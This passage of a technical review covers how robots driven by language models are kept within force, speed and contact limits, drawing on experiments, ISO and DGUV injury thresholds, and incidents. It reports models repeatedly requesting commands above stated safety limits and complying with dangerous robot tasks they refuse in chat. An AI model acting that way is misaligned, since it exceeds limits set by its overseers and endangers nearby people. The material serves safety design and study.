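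Larger models also try to exceed their limits. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) connected four models from early 2026 to robots through a layer of code that blocks any command above 1.0 meter per second or 1.5 radians per second. They gave each model ten prompts, such as "Go as fast as you can", ten times each on a small wheeled robot. Although the models could see the limits, all four tried actions that the code had to block, and it blocked every one. This happened in 9% of cases with GPT-5.2, 14% with Claude Opus 4.6, 31% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 43% with Llama 4 Maverick.

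The researchers then hid the numeric limits from GPT-5.2 but kept enforcing them. Blocked attempts rose from 9% to 12%, and from 14% to 22% in ROSA, another framework for controlling robots with language models. With 100 prompts per condition, either difference could be chance, but the rate rose in both frameworks, and stating the limit takes almost no effort. A designer should both state the limit to the model and enforce it in code, so that the model plans within the limit and the code blocks any command that still exceeds it.

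A model may also behave less safely when it controls a robot than it does in text. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, dangerous requests such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests in text but 18% to 25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Refusing a dangerous task is different from staying within a numeric limit, and a force limit would not help with the burner because a robot can set the can down gently.

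### A force ceiling that no recovery step can raise

A language model can help choose a limit without being able to change it later. In *FORGE-plus* (Rah and Oh, July 2026), a simulated robot arm pushes a gear onto a shaft with 0.4 millimeters of clearance. Before the arm starts, a language model reads a text description of the part, including its name and material, and sets a force ceiling of about 10 newtons for a plastic gear or 100 for a steel one. Code caps this ceiling at 120 newtons, then clamps every force command to the resulting limit.

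If the gear jams, the model reads a short summary of the recent forces and picks one of five options: back off and try again, wiggle, rotate, grasp the gear again, or give up. None of these options raises the ceiling. If the model returns a different ceiling, the code overwrites it with the original.

Rah and Oh compared this with a robot that presses harder after every failed attempt, raising its force ceiling by 25% each time. In every run, they made the gear slip in the grip, tilting it 7 to 10 degrees, too far to fit on the shaft. Each simulated plastic gear had its own breaking force, about 38 ± 5 newtons, which neither the model nor the robot had access to. The table gives results for two grippers, with 25 runs per cell.

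| What the robot did after a jam | Franka: seated | Franka: broken | Robotiq: seated | Robotiq: broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed harder | 4% | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| Model chose from the menu, ceiling fixed | 64% | 12% | 40% | 12% |
| No recovery step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Pressing harder broke 24 of 25 gears on the Franka gripper. On the Robotiq gripper it did no damage but didn't help, because the tilted gear never took the load and so the higher force limit had no effect. More force can't straighten a tilted gear, so only grasping it again helped. A user who sees a jam and says "harder" would be asking for the same mistake, but in this design the language model can't raise the force limit.

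The ceiling did not prevent all the damage. Three gears broke in each menu cell with the ceiling unchanged, and a robot with the Robotiq gripper and no recovery step broke five. Its contact forces reached 50.5 newtons under a ceiling of about 10.

### Why a ceiling below the breaking force is not enough

Rah and Oh also tested a ceiling set 5 newtons below each gear's breaking force, a value that is normally hidden. It averaged about 33 newtons. If the ceiling bounded the force on the gear, no gear could break.

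| Ceiling for the plastic gear | Seated | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 N, chosen from the description | 100% | 0% |
| 5 N below the gear's own breaking force | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| 60 N for every part | 0% | 100% |

The cheating ceiling broke half the gears because the clamp limits the commanded force, not the contact force. The motors push with at most 33 newtons, but the gear also has to stop the moving arm. Suppose the arm brings 2 kilograms to the contact at 5 centimeters per second, and the shaft stops it in 5 milliseconds. That takes 2 × 0.05 / 0.005 = 20 newtons on average, in addition to the motors' push. In the simulation, contact forces peaked at 45 to 54 newtons under the 33-newton ceiling, about one and a half times the command.

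A limit on position or speed controls contact force even less directly. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* that commanding a position inside a stiff surface produces large forces. As with the spring-like gripper in the Tabero experiment, the force depends on the stiffness. An arm that aims 5 millimeters below a tabletop presses with 5 newtons if the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per meter, and with 250 newtons if it is 50,000.

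The ceiling therefore has to allow for contact forces greater than the commanded force. The weakest 1% of these gears break at or below about 38 − 2.33 × 5 = 26 newtons. Under the 10-newton ceiling, the largest contact force in 200 clean insertions was 20.2 newtons, about twice the command. To keep twice the command below 26 newtons, the ceiling should be at most 13. The model's 10-newton ceiling meets this limit, but it is adequate only for clean insertions, because the jammed gear took five times the command. When a gear jams, the robot needs to stop pushing quickly as well as limit its force.

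A clamp also has no effect on commands that bypass it. Rah and Oh's robot used stiff position drives to carry parts between stations, and a timeout once switched them on while a gear was wedged. The drives crushed the gear with 213 newtons, well above the 120-newton cap on any force the model could request. They now start only when the contact force is below half a newton.

A stop triggered by measured contact force would cover every path, but Rah and Oh leave it as an open design choice. The force would still overshoot the stop's threshold. The gripper from the squeezing example would overshoot by up to 20 newtons if it closes at 10 millimeters per second and stops within a tenth of a second. A robot near people therefore needs the low command ceiling and the slow approach as well as the measured stop.

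### Ranges, speed caps and clipping

Other systems place the limit elsewhere. *MOMO* (Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people adjust an industrial arm by voice, touch or a web page. For spoken requests, a language model picks one of a few prepared functions and fills in its arguments. *FreeSpeed* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make a trained robot policy run faster or slower without retraining it, and its simulated robot has a limit on every movement step.

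| Source | Limit | What happens to a value outside it | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rah and Oh | ceiling per object, at most 120 N | code reduces it to the ceiling | commanded force |
| Knauer and colleagues | 5 to 30 N for surface finishing | code rejects it | requested force |
| Cardenas and colleagues | 1.0 m/s and 1.5 rad/s | code rejects it and returns the reason | requested speed |
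| Hu and colleagues, simulated robot | 5 cm per step along each axis | controller cuts each axis separately | commanded movement |

None of these four limits acts on a measured force or speed. They differ mainly in how they handle a bad value.

Rejecting a value lets the model reconsider or ask the person, but meanwhile the robot keeps doing what it was doing. MOMO's tool speed has a permitted range of 3 to 16 and a default of 6. If someone says "as slow as you can" and the model requests 1, the code rejects the request and the tool continues at 6 until the model requests a permitted value. Using 3, the nearest permitted value, would serve the person better. Some models repeat a blocked command unchanged, which accounted for 19% of failures overall in ROSClaw and 31% of Llama 4's. If this happened while a robot was holding a tilted jug, it would keep pouring.

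Reducing a value that exceeds the limit avoids a wait but hides the change from the person. Someone who asks a robot to press with 40 newtons and gets 30 may decide that the robot is weak and push its hand down. The robot should reduce the value and tell the person that it has done so.

Limiting each request doesn't always limit the total change. MOMO accepts a speed-up of at most 100% per request. In a system where each request applied to the result of the last one, three 100% speed-ups would give eight times the original speed, and each would pass the check. The code should check the resulting speed.

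ROSClaw checks speed on one command channel, but a robot usually has others, as well as settings that the model could rewrite. To keep the model from bypassing this check, Cardenas and colleagues permit only listed channels and block everything else, including all changes to settings. The list includes a navigation program that drives the robot to a goal, and the speed on those trips depends on that program's own configuration. The check covers only speed, although an optional guard blocks forward motion when a laser scanner detects an obstacle within 35 centimeters.

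### When clipping changes the direction

The simulated controller in FreeSpeed limits movement along each axis separately, which can take the robot off its planned path. Suppose a step should move the hand 8 centimeters forward and 4 to the left, and the limit is 5 centimeters per axis. The controller clips the forward part to 5 and leaves the leftward part at 4. Over 20 centimeters of forward travel, the planned path moves 10 centimeters to the left and the clipped path moves 16. A person's hand 15 centimeters to the left would be clear of the planned path but in the way of the clipped one.

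Rotation makes this worse for a robot that pours. If a jug should travel 60 centimeters in six steps while tilting 10 degrees in each, the controller halves the travel in each step but not the tilt, since 10 degrees is within its rotation limit. After six steps the jug has tilted 60 degrees and is still 30 centimeters short of the mug.

The fix is to scale every part of the movement by the same factor. Multiplying the 8 and 4 centimeters by 5/8 gives 5 and 2.5, so the hand follows the planned path more slowly. Limiting the total length of the step is better still, because a limit of 5 centimeters on each of three axes allows a diagonal step of 8.7 centimeters.

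Hu and colleagues recognized the distortion and solved it differently. At double speed, 59.7% of the robot's actions exceeded the limit, so they widened it fourfold for every run at a changed speed. The largest action they then observed was 1.52 times the old limit, so no action reached the new one. Widening the limit is reasonable in a simulation that compares speeds, but people will also be tempted to do it in a kitchen if the limit interferes with "quickly" more than half the time.

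### Who chooses the number

The people who set these limits mostly had the task in mind. Knauer and colleagues started from the force used in their demonstrations, 15 newtons, and widened the range in both directions as far as the robot still behaved sensibly. They state that the resulting ranges apply only to this workcell, its tools and its skills, and that another setup needs new ones. So 30 newtons is a sensible ceiling for that polishing tool on that workpiece, but it doesn't show how much force is safe for a hand resting there. The permitted values for people come from research on injury and pain.

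Other settings can also weaken a limit. MOMO lets a person push the moving arm to correct its path, and to allow this it disables the robot's collision stop while the feature is on. The robot relies on yielding to the push instead. Anyone who copies the force range to another robot should check which protections were active when the designers chose it.

A limit can also be so high that it rarely takes effect. On FreeSpeed's real robot, each step could cover at most 35 millimeters, which is 1.05 meters per second at 30 steps a second. No command reached that limit. An arm moving that fast would reach a person's hand 20 centimeters away in about 0.2 seconds, so the limit may protect the motors but would hardly protect the person.

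A single force ceiling for all objects will be too high for some and too low for others. With a 60-newton ceiling, FORGE-plus broke every plastic gear, while a 10-newton ceiling would leave many steel parts unassembled. Setting a ceiling for each object solves this, but a person or system then has to identify each one. In FORGE-plus, an operator describes the object. If the operator enters "steel" for a plastic gear, the model allows 100 newtons and the code enforces that limit.

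A safer arrangement combines several ceilings and uses the lowest:

$$F_{\max} = \min(F_{\text{model}},\ F_{\text{task}},\ F_{\text{person}})$$

Here $F_{\text{model}}$ is the model's choice for this object, $F_{\text{task}}$ is a designer's limit for the job, and $F_{\text{person}}$ applies whenever a body part could be in contact. The model can lower the result but never raise it above either of the other two. In a cell that handles only plastic gears, a task limit of 13 newtons would make it harmless for the model to mistake a gear for steel.

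Some tasks also need a minimum force. If a finger between the gripper and the mug lowers the maximum force below the 17 newtons that the mug may need, no force satisfies both limits, and the robot should leave the mug on the table until the finger is gone. The designer has to decide in advance which limit the robot should break if this happens while it is holding the mug in the air.

### The dancing robot at Haidilao

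A limit that works in one place can also fail a meter away. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot at a Haidilao restaurant in Cupertino, California, part of a Chinese hot pot chain, danced too close to a table and knocked plates and chopsticks to the floor. This happened a few weeks before a video of it spread in March 2026. One employee grabbed the robot from behind while trying to reach its control app, two more came to help, and all three had to duck under its swinging arms. The only damage was a few spilled sauces.

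Accounts of the cause differ. An employee blamed human error, saying that someone had "pressed the 'crazy dance' in a tight space", according to The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos*. Haidilao blamed the location. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*, the company said that staff had brought the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request, and that the limited space affected its movement. The quoted part does not mention a wrong button. Haidilao also said that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control" and that its actions were preprogrammed, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*.

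Both accounts can be true, and in both the robot did what its program specified. The vigorous dance was presumably fine in an open space, and the table was fine next to a robot that only waves, but nothing made the intensity of the dance depend on the space around the robot. No report mentions a language model, but one that turned "dance wildly" into the same program would have the same result.

Fraunhofer IPA's 30% rule would have slowed the arms whichever account is right, if it were enforced in code and triggered by any person within a meter. Slow arms can still sweep a pot of boiling broth off a table, so the robot also should not start a full-reach dance when anything is within reach of its arms. A stop button on the robot's back would also have helped the employee who grabbed it from behind and was still trying to reach the control app.

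## Force, pressure and speed limits for contact with people

The best-known limits for contact with people are in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. It lists a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body and explains how to calculate a maximum speed from the force limit for a robot of a given mass. These limits are fixed, so they apply however the robot interprets "quickly".

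The specification covers only industrial robots. In its introduction, ISO (2016) calls collaborative operation a developing field and expects the values to change in later editions. In 2025, ISO moved most of the requirements into ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for companies that install industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the texts and finds that the rules for assessing contact now bind anyone who claims to meet the standard. The limit tables, in Annex M, are informative (advisory), but the binding text refers to them and requires installers to measure contact forces and pressures. The limit values did not change in the move.

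The 2025 edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", because the same light arm can be harmless when holding a sponge and dangerous when holding a knife.

Both documents describe four ways for people to work near a running robot. In a monitored stop, the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space. In hand guiding, the person steers the arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as a person approaches and stops before they can touch. Power and force limiting is the only one that lets a robot touch someone while it moves on its own, as long as force and pressure stay below the limits. A robot that hands over mugs or wipes a person's arms has to work this way, at least for the last few centimeters.

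The limits distinguish two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, something holds the body part in place, as when a gripper presses a hand against a table. In transient contact, the body part can recoil, and the impact lasts less than half a second.

### Where the limits come from

The German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) commissioned much of the research behind the limits and reprints them in a free guide. These are some of the values in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017):

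| Body region | Force, quasi-static (N) | Pressure, quasi-static (N/cm²) | Factor for transient contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 to 130 | none |
| Face | 65 | 110 | none |
| Chest | 140 | 120 to 170 | 2 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 2 |
| Upper arm and elbow | 150 | 190 to 220 | 2 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 180 to 190 | 2 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190 to 300 | 2 |

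The pressure limits, unlike the force limits, come from a study in which researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small plunger against 29 points on the bodies of 100 adults and recorded when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. DGUV's limit is the third quartile of those thresholds, so three quarters of the participants had begun to feel pain at or below it. A robot that stays within the pressure limits can therefore still hurt people a little.

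The force limits come from a review of 180 injury publications. DGUV set them below the level at which even minor injuries begin (level 1 on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors use to grade injuries). A contact has to satisfy both the force limit and the pressure limit. The pressure limit protects against edges and points. The force limit matters most for broad or padded surfaces, which may produce little pressure but can still overload deeper tissue or knock someone over.

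Tissue tolerates a short impact better than a lasting squeeze, so the limits for transient contact are twice those for lasting contact. DGUV took this factor from two older studies, which pointed to factors of at least two and usually more. The doubling doesn't apply to the head and face. DGUV wants installers to arrange the workplace so that the robot can't reach the head, and it rules out any contact with the eyes or larynx.

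### From a force limit to a speed limit

A sensor can measure 280 newtons on someone's chest only after the arm has hit it, so a robot also needs a limit on its speed before contact. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, derive the limit in the specification from a model with two masses and a spring. The robot is a mass $m_{\text{robot}}$ moving at speed $v$, the body part is a mass $m_{\text{body}}$ at rest, and the flesh between them is a spring of stiffness $k$. Both are effective masses, the masses that the arm and the body part present at the point and in the direction of contact.

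The robot slows down as it compresses the spring, and the body part speeds up. The compression, and with it the force, is greatest at the moment when both move at the same speed $v_*$. Momentum doesn't change during the impact, so

$$v_* = \frac{m_{\text{robot}}}{m_{\text{robot}} + m_{\text{body}}}\, v$$

The kinetic energy before the impact is $\tfrac{1}{2} m_{\text{robot}} v^2$. At the moment of greatest compression it is $\tfrac{1}{2}(m_{\text{robot}} + m_{\text{body}})\, v_*^2$, and the difference has gone into the spring:

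$$\Delta E = \frac{1}{2}\,\mu\, v^2, \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{body}}}$$

The quantity $\mu$, the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force $F$ stores the energy $F^2/(2k)$. Setting this equal to $\Delta E$ and solving for the speed gives

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\,\mu}}$$

For a permitted force $F$, $v$ is the fastest permitted approach speed. If the person is moving toward the robot, $v$ is the relative speed, so the person's own speed counts toward the limit even when the arm is moving slowly.

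The specification derives the formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part don't bounce apart. Critics have objected that in real impacts they do. Zanella and colleagues point out that the assumption isn't needed, because the force peaks at the greatest compression, before any rebound.

### A 10-kilogram arm, a hand and a chest

The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of its moving parts. An arm with 16 kilograms of moving parts that carries 2 kilograms has an estimated effective mass of 10 kilograms. DGUV's guide gives the forces in the table above and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimeter for the hand and 25 for the chest.

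For the body masses, the usual figures are 0.6 kilograms for a hand and 40 for a chest. Both agree with the speed limits that Zanella and colleagues calculated for a Franka Panda, a research arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms by the same estimate. In the model, the limit for a clamped body part divided by the limit for a free one is

$$\frac{v_{\text{clamped}}}{v_{\text{free}}} = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{m_{\text{body}}}{m_{\text{robot}} + m_{\text{body}}}}$$

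Their results for the hand have a ratio of 0.156, which corresponds to a hand mass of 0.59 kilograms. Because of rounding, the chest mass could be anywhere from about 31 to 100 kilograms, but the chest speed limit for a 10-kilogram arm varies only between 0.64 and 0.59 meters per second over that range.

| Contact | Permitted force | Stiffness | Body mass | Reduced mass | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
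| Free hand | 2 × 140 = 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 0.57 kg | 1.4 m/s |
| Free chest | 2 × 140 = 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 8 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Clamped hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | cannot move | 10 kg | 0.16 m/s |

The formula takes stiffness in newtons per meter, so the speed limit for the free hand is 280 / √(75,000 × 0.57).

The speed limit for contact with the chest is lower than for the hand, even though the chest is softer and has the same force limit. The hand is light enough for the robot to push aside, while the chest stays mostly in place and absorbs the blow. If the hand is clamped, it can't move away and the permitted force is halved, so its speed limit falls by a factor of more than eight.

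Zanella and colleagues' speeds for the hand are about 40% higher than a limit of 140 newtons allows, and they match a limit near 200 newtons. DGUV's limit of 140 newtons is safer to use.

### The clamped case is the weak point

A designer who follows the specification literally would allow 0.68 meters per second instead of 0.16. According to Zanella and colleagues, the specification lowers the permitted force for clamped contact but keeps the same body mass, as though the hand could still recoil. The calculation then uses 140 newtons and a reduced mass of 0.57 kilograms. If a table holds the hand in place, a 10-kilogram arm moving at 0.68 meters per second produces a peak force of 588 newtons, more than four times the limit. Zanella and colleagues therefore recommend treating the mass of a clamped body part as infinite, as in the table above. The difference is greatest for the neck, arms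 and hands, and hands are the part people are most likely to put between a gripper and a table.

Even 0.16 is too fast if the motors keep pushing, because the model includes only the energy of the moving arm. With a constant push $F_d$ from the motors, the peak force on a clamped hand is

$$F_{\text{peak}} = F_d + \sqrt{F_d^2 + k\, m_{\text{robot}}\, v^2}$$

At 0.16 meters per second and a push of 50 newtons, the force peaks at 199 newtons instead of 140. To stay at 140, the arm would have to approach at 0.09 meters per second. DGUV's guide is more lenient and would accept the 199 newtons, because it allows a brief peak of up to twice the limit at the start of a clamp if the lasting force stays below 140. A robot near a table edge still needs limits on both speed and push. DGUV also requires that a trapped person can always free themselves, for instance with a switch that releases the arm's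 brakes.

Even for a free hand, measurement can give a stricter speed limit than the formula. To get repeatable results, DGUV's procedure fixes the measuring device in place for every test, including tests of impacts in open space, so the device can't recoil as a hand would. By the same model, a 10-kilogram arm moving at the calculated free-hand limit of 1.4 meters per second would exert nearly 1,200 newtons on the device. To stay below 280 newtons, the arm would have to move no faster than 0.32 meters per second.

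### "Quickly" and "firmly" under the limits

Suppose a robot with this arm works where it might bump into someone's chest but can't trap them, and someone says "quickly". A controller that the language model can't override sets the arm's speed to the smaller of the requested speed and 0.63 meters per second.

| Speed chosen for "quickly" | Peak force on the chest without the limit | Speed with the limit | Peak force with the limit |
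|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 134 N | 0.3 m/s | 134 N |
| 1 m/s | 447 N | 0.63 m/s | 280 N |
| 3 m/s | 1,342 N | 0.63 m/s | 280 N |

The last column would be the same for a speed of 30 meters per second, if the model had confused meters with centimeters, or if a user had said "faster" five times.

"Firmly" works similarly, with the force limit instead of the speed limit. If the robot's gripper closes on somebody's hand, the force may not exceed 140 newtons, whether the model read the word as 20 newtons or 200. Capping the command at 140 newtons would not ensure this, because the jammed gears in FORGE-plus took up to five times the commanded force. To keep such a spike below 140 newtons, the command would have to stay below 28 newtons.

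A sharp edge lowers the limit much further. If a tool presses on the back of a hand with an edge of 0.2 square centimeters, the pressure limit of 190 newtons per square centimeter allows only 38 newtons. For a clamped hand, this edge lowers the speed limit from 0.16 to 0.04 meters per second. DGUV advises rounding or padding the edges or using elastic grippers. If the pressure is still too high at lower speed and force, it advises changing the design.

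Ordinary code between the model and the motors, such as a clamp in a Python program, may prevent many unpleasant contacts, but under DGUV's rules the robot must be safe without it. DGUV counts only safety functions toward meeting the limits. Their control circuits must meet a set reliability level and have two channels, so that one fault doesn't disable them. During the measurements, the installer has to switch off every other limit on force or speed, or assume the highest force and speed the robot can reach, so the test already covers the worst possible reading of "quickly".

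A person must also hold an enabling switch while changing the safety limits, so a language model can't change them on its own.

A robot that doesn't know what it might hit has to move slowly enough to be safe for the most sensitive body part it can reach. For the Panda arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.15 meters per second if the robot might hit a face, and 0.10 if it might also trap one. At 0.10, moving a mug 60 centimeters takes six seconds. A robot that could reliably tell that only an arm or a torso was in its way, and that the arm or torso couldn't be trapped, might move more than ten times as fast. Zanella and colleagues add that most factories lack a system that can do this, partly because the technology isn't reliable enough yet.

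### How far to trust the numbers

The most basic criticism of these limits is that they rest on little data. Pei (2026), in *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era*, reports that later biomechanical studies describe most of them as preliminary because they rest on unverified data from the literature. DGUV doesn't really dispute this. According to its *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, follow-up projects with the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation have since measured limits for blunt and semi-sharp impacts directly, to check the older values and the estimated factors. DGUV has submitted the results to the standards committees for the next revision.

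The doubled force limit for short impacts seems too high for at least the upper arm, where it is 300 newtons. Pei cites measurements at the deltoid, the muscle over the shoulder, where the impact threshold was about 272 newtons for a cylinder and 168 for a wedge. The pressure limit might prevent wedge impacts above that threshold, but it probably wouldn't do so for the cylinder. How much this matters depends on whether the thresholds mark pain or injury, since the force limits come from injury data. A person hit with 300 newtons on the upper arm may well be in pain without being injured.

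The sources disagree about whether a larger contact area permits more force. Zanella and colleagues treat the force limits in the table as cautious values for a contact of at most one square centimeter. If the real area is 2 square centimeters, they argue, the permitted force and speed both double. DGUV's account doesn't support this, because its force limits come from a separate body of evidence and apply whatever the contact area. On the back of the hand, a pressure of 190 newtons per square centimeter reaches the force limit of 140 newtons at an area of 0.74 square centimeters. More area allows more force only up to that point, and a larger pad makes the contact more comfortable but doesn't permit a faster robot. DGUV's reading is safer, particularly for large soft surfaces, where the force on deeper tissue is the main concern.

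Half the moving mass plus the load is also a crude estimate of how heavy the robot is. An arm presents different masses in different directions, much as a door is easy to push at the handle and hard to push near the hinge. The more exact formula is

$$m_u = \frac{1}{u^\top J M^{-1} J^\top u}$$

where $u$ is the direction of the contact, $M$ describes the inertia of the joints, and $J$ relates the motion of the joints to the motion of the point that hits. For the Panda arm, Zanella and colleagues found that the crude estimate usually errs on the safe side. It cuts the average speed limit for a free chest to 57% of what the exact formula allows, and for a free hand only to 90%, because there the hand's own small mass dominates. In some poses, however, the arm is heavier than the estimate, and the crude limit is then too high. The exact formula can fix this, but it needs an accurate model of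 the arm and its load, and a system that knows where the contact will come from.

Some researchers would prefer to limit energy instead of force. Laboratories have measured how much energy breaks bones and tears tissue, and these values vary less between people than pain does. But energy predicts pain poorly, as Zanella and colleagues illustrate with a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy. Most of the data also come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and accident reconstructions, and provide little evidence about minor injuries. Pain begins at lower loads than injury, so limits based on pain should be cautious for injury too, but they don't cover every kind of contact. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) adds thresholds for shearing contact at the hand and finger, using pig tissue in place of human tissue.

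The standards were written with robot arms in mind, and Pei found none that addresses how a robot hand with several fingers can pinch or crush. A person's finger could get caught between two robot fingers or in a closing joint. The general limits for human hands and fingers still offer guidance, but a robot hand has many small contact surfaces, and each would need its own test.

### Enforcing the limits while the robot moves

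A fixed speed limit is easy to enforce, but it makes the robot slow all the time. Much recent research tries to raise the limit when it is safe. One widely used tool is the control barrier function, a condition on the robot's next movement that keeps the robot within a set of safe states. A filter changes each command as little as possible to satisfy the condition, whether the command comes from a language model, a learned policy or a person with a joystick.

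Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, apply this to speed and separation monitoring. The conventional rule assumes that a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second while the robot reacts and brakes, and that 25 centimeters must remain between them at the end. For a robot that reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 meters per second squared, the largest permitted speed at distance $d$ is

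$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{1.6^2 + 0.375^2 + 5\,(d - 0.25)} - 0.375 - 1.6$$

with $d$ in meters and 0.375 as the product of the reaction time and the braking rate. At 2 meters the robot may move at 1.4 meters per second, at 1 meter at 0.56, and at 49 centimeters it has to stand still. "Quickly" therefore means less and less as the person comes closer.

The rule is also very cautious. In a 15,000-second simulation of a pick-and-place task, a robot that followed it ran at 15% of its planned speed on average and completed 41 laps. Parma and colleagues instead measure how the person is moving, including their acceleration, and predict 500 times a second how close the robot would come to them if it started braking now. A first version completed 994 laps but strayed far from its path to avoid people, which is dangerous if a wall or another person is beside the path. A second version can slow down along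 the path and leave it only by a limited amount. It reduced the average deviation by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real industrial arm. If no safe command exists, the robot brakes as hard as it can.

A robot that has to stop 49 centimeters from a person can't hand them a mug. It could use separation monitoring to cross the room, then switch to power and force limiting for the handover, where the limit depends on whether the person's hand is free or clamped.

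Some controllers limit the robot's energy by treating it as if it came from a tank. The software initially fills the tank with no more energy than an impact may deliver, and stops the controller from adding energy to the robot once the tank is empty. For the 10-kilogram arm and a clamped hand, the permitted energy is $140^2/(2 \times 75{,}000)$, or 0.13 joules. With a free hand the arm may carry 9.2 joules, because most of that energy stays with the arm when it pushes the hand away. A designer who fills the tank for a free hand therefore allows 70 times too much energy if the hand is trapped. A tank that is too small empties before the task is done. A very large tank still satisfies the mathematical condition for stability but doesn't protect anyone, and Zanella and colleagues call it a misconception that meeting this condition implies safety.

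Energy limits also don't account for how fast the energy arrives, so newer controllers limit power as well. According to Zanella and colleagues, one recent design can strictly cap either energy or power at a given moment, but not both, which makes the design hard to check against the standard.

### Robots and contacts outside the standard

These documents don't cover most of the robots that people talk to in everyday language. ISO (2025) excludes consumer products for the household, service robots to which the public has access, medical and healthcare uses, aids for people with physical impairments, and machines that lift or carry people. That leaves out robots that pour tea at home, feed people or help them out of a chair, as well as the dancing robot at Haidilao. The standard also doesn't cover hazards from loads that are themselves dangerous, such as molten metal. An arm that touches someone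 well within the force limits can still scald them with what it carries.

ISO has a separate standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, first published in 2014. The industrial limits are still a reasonable starting point for a home robot, and ISO's 2016 text suggests that its safety principles can be useful elsewhere. But the Mainz participants were healthy adults. A child, or a person of 85 with thin skin and brittle bones, may tolerate much less, so designers should lower the limits for home use.

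A lawsuit against Figure AI, a California company that wants to put humanoid robots in homes, shows why this gap matters. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued for wrongful termination in federal court on November 21, 2025. He claims he warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, 2025). His complaint alleges that the F.02 model produced more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull in internal impact tests, and that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash into a steel refrigerator door (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

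Notebookcheck's *Whistleblower lawsuit claims Figure AI robots have the strength to fracture skulls* reports that Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance. A spokesperson also said the company would discredit the allegations in court. In early December 2026, more than a year later, no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026), so the forces are still one side's allegation. Even if they are accurate, ISO 10218-2 wouldn't apply to such a robot in someone's kitchen, and the same article reports Figure's own count of 420 household trials in 30 homes. In a factory, the limit for the forehead would be 130 newtons, with no allowance for a short impact.

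The limits also assume that contact is accidental, but a robot that washes, massages or exercises somebody touches them deliberately, perhaps for half an hour. A washing robot that presses on a forearm with 100 newtons for ten minutes stays well below the limit of 160 newtons, but that isn't gentle and might do harm. Zanella and colleagues note that long or repeated loading can strain tissue, joints and muscles in ways that existing standards don't address.

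Physical therapists show patients what a word like "gently" means by applying the force. *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (Tejwani, Velazquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a therapist who tells a patient that she will lift their leg gently. The patient doesn't know how gently until she starts to push. The researchers tried to teach a robot the same connection between words and force. Ten people moved a robot arm to match phrases such as "slowly forward" while a sensor recorded the force. They also felt recorded forces and described them in words. A neural network learned from these pairs to translate phrases into forces and forces into phrases.

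A model like that can give a better first guess at "gently", and it represents how long a force lasts as well as how strong it is. It can't set a safe limit, because data from ten people moving a robot arm reveal little about what a sore shoulder can bear. A robot meant to touch people therefore needs its own limits, such as the 20 newtons for wiping a forearm, well below those for accidental contact. It also needs a limit on how long it may press on one spot, and the patient should be able to end the contact by pulling away.

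## Heat: what bounds a scald

Force limits do not prevent scalds. If near-boiling water leaves a jug at 15 ml per second and falls 20 centimeters onto someone's hand, it lands at about 2 meters per second and presses with only 0.03 newtons. Robot safety researchers seem to pay little attention to this hazard. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that recent work on physical safety emphasizes avoiding collisions, building robots that yield on contact, and coping with hardware failures and falls.

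### Temperature, time and depth

Doctors grade a burn by its depth. A first-degree burn stays in the epidermis, the thin outer layer of the skin. A second-degree burn reaches into the dermis, the next layer down, which is about 2 millimeters thick. A third-degree burn goes all the way through the dermis and often needs a skin graft.

The depth depends on how hot the tissue becomes and how long it stays hot. In the 1940s the researchers Moritz and Henriques scalded pig and human skin under controlled conditions, and their work led to a formula that burn models still use. Bourdon, Nelson-Cheeseman and Abraham (2017), in *Review of the initial treatment and avoidance of scald injuries*, write it as

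$$\Omega = \ln\frac{c(0)}{c(t)} = \int_0^t A\, e^{-E_a/(R\,T)}\, d\tau$$

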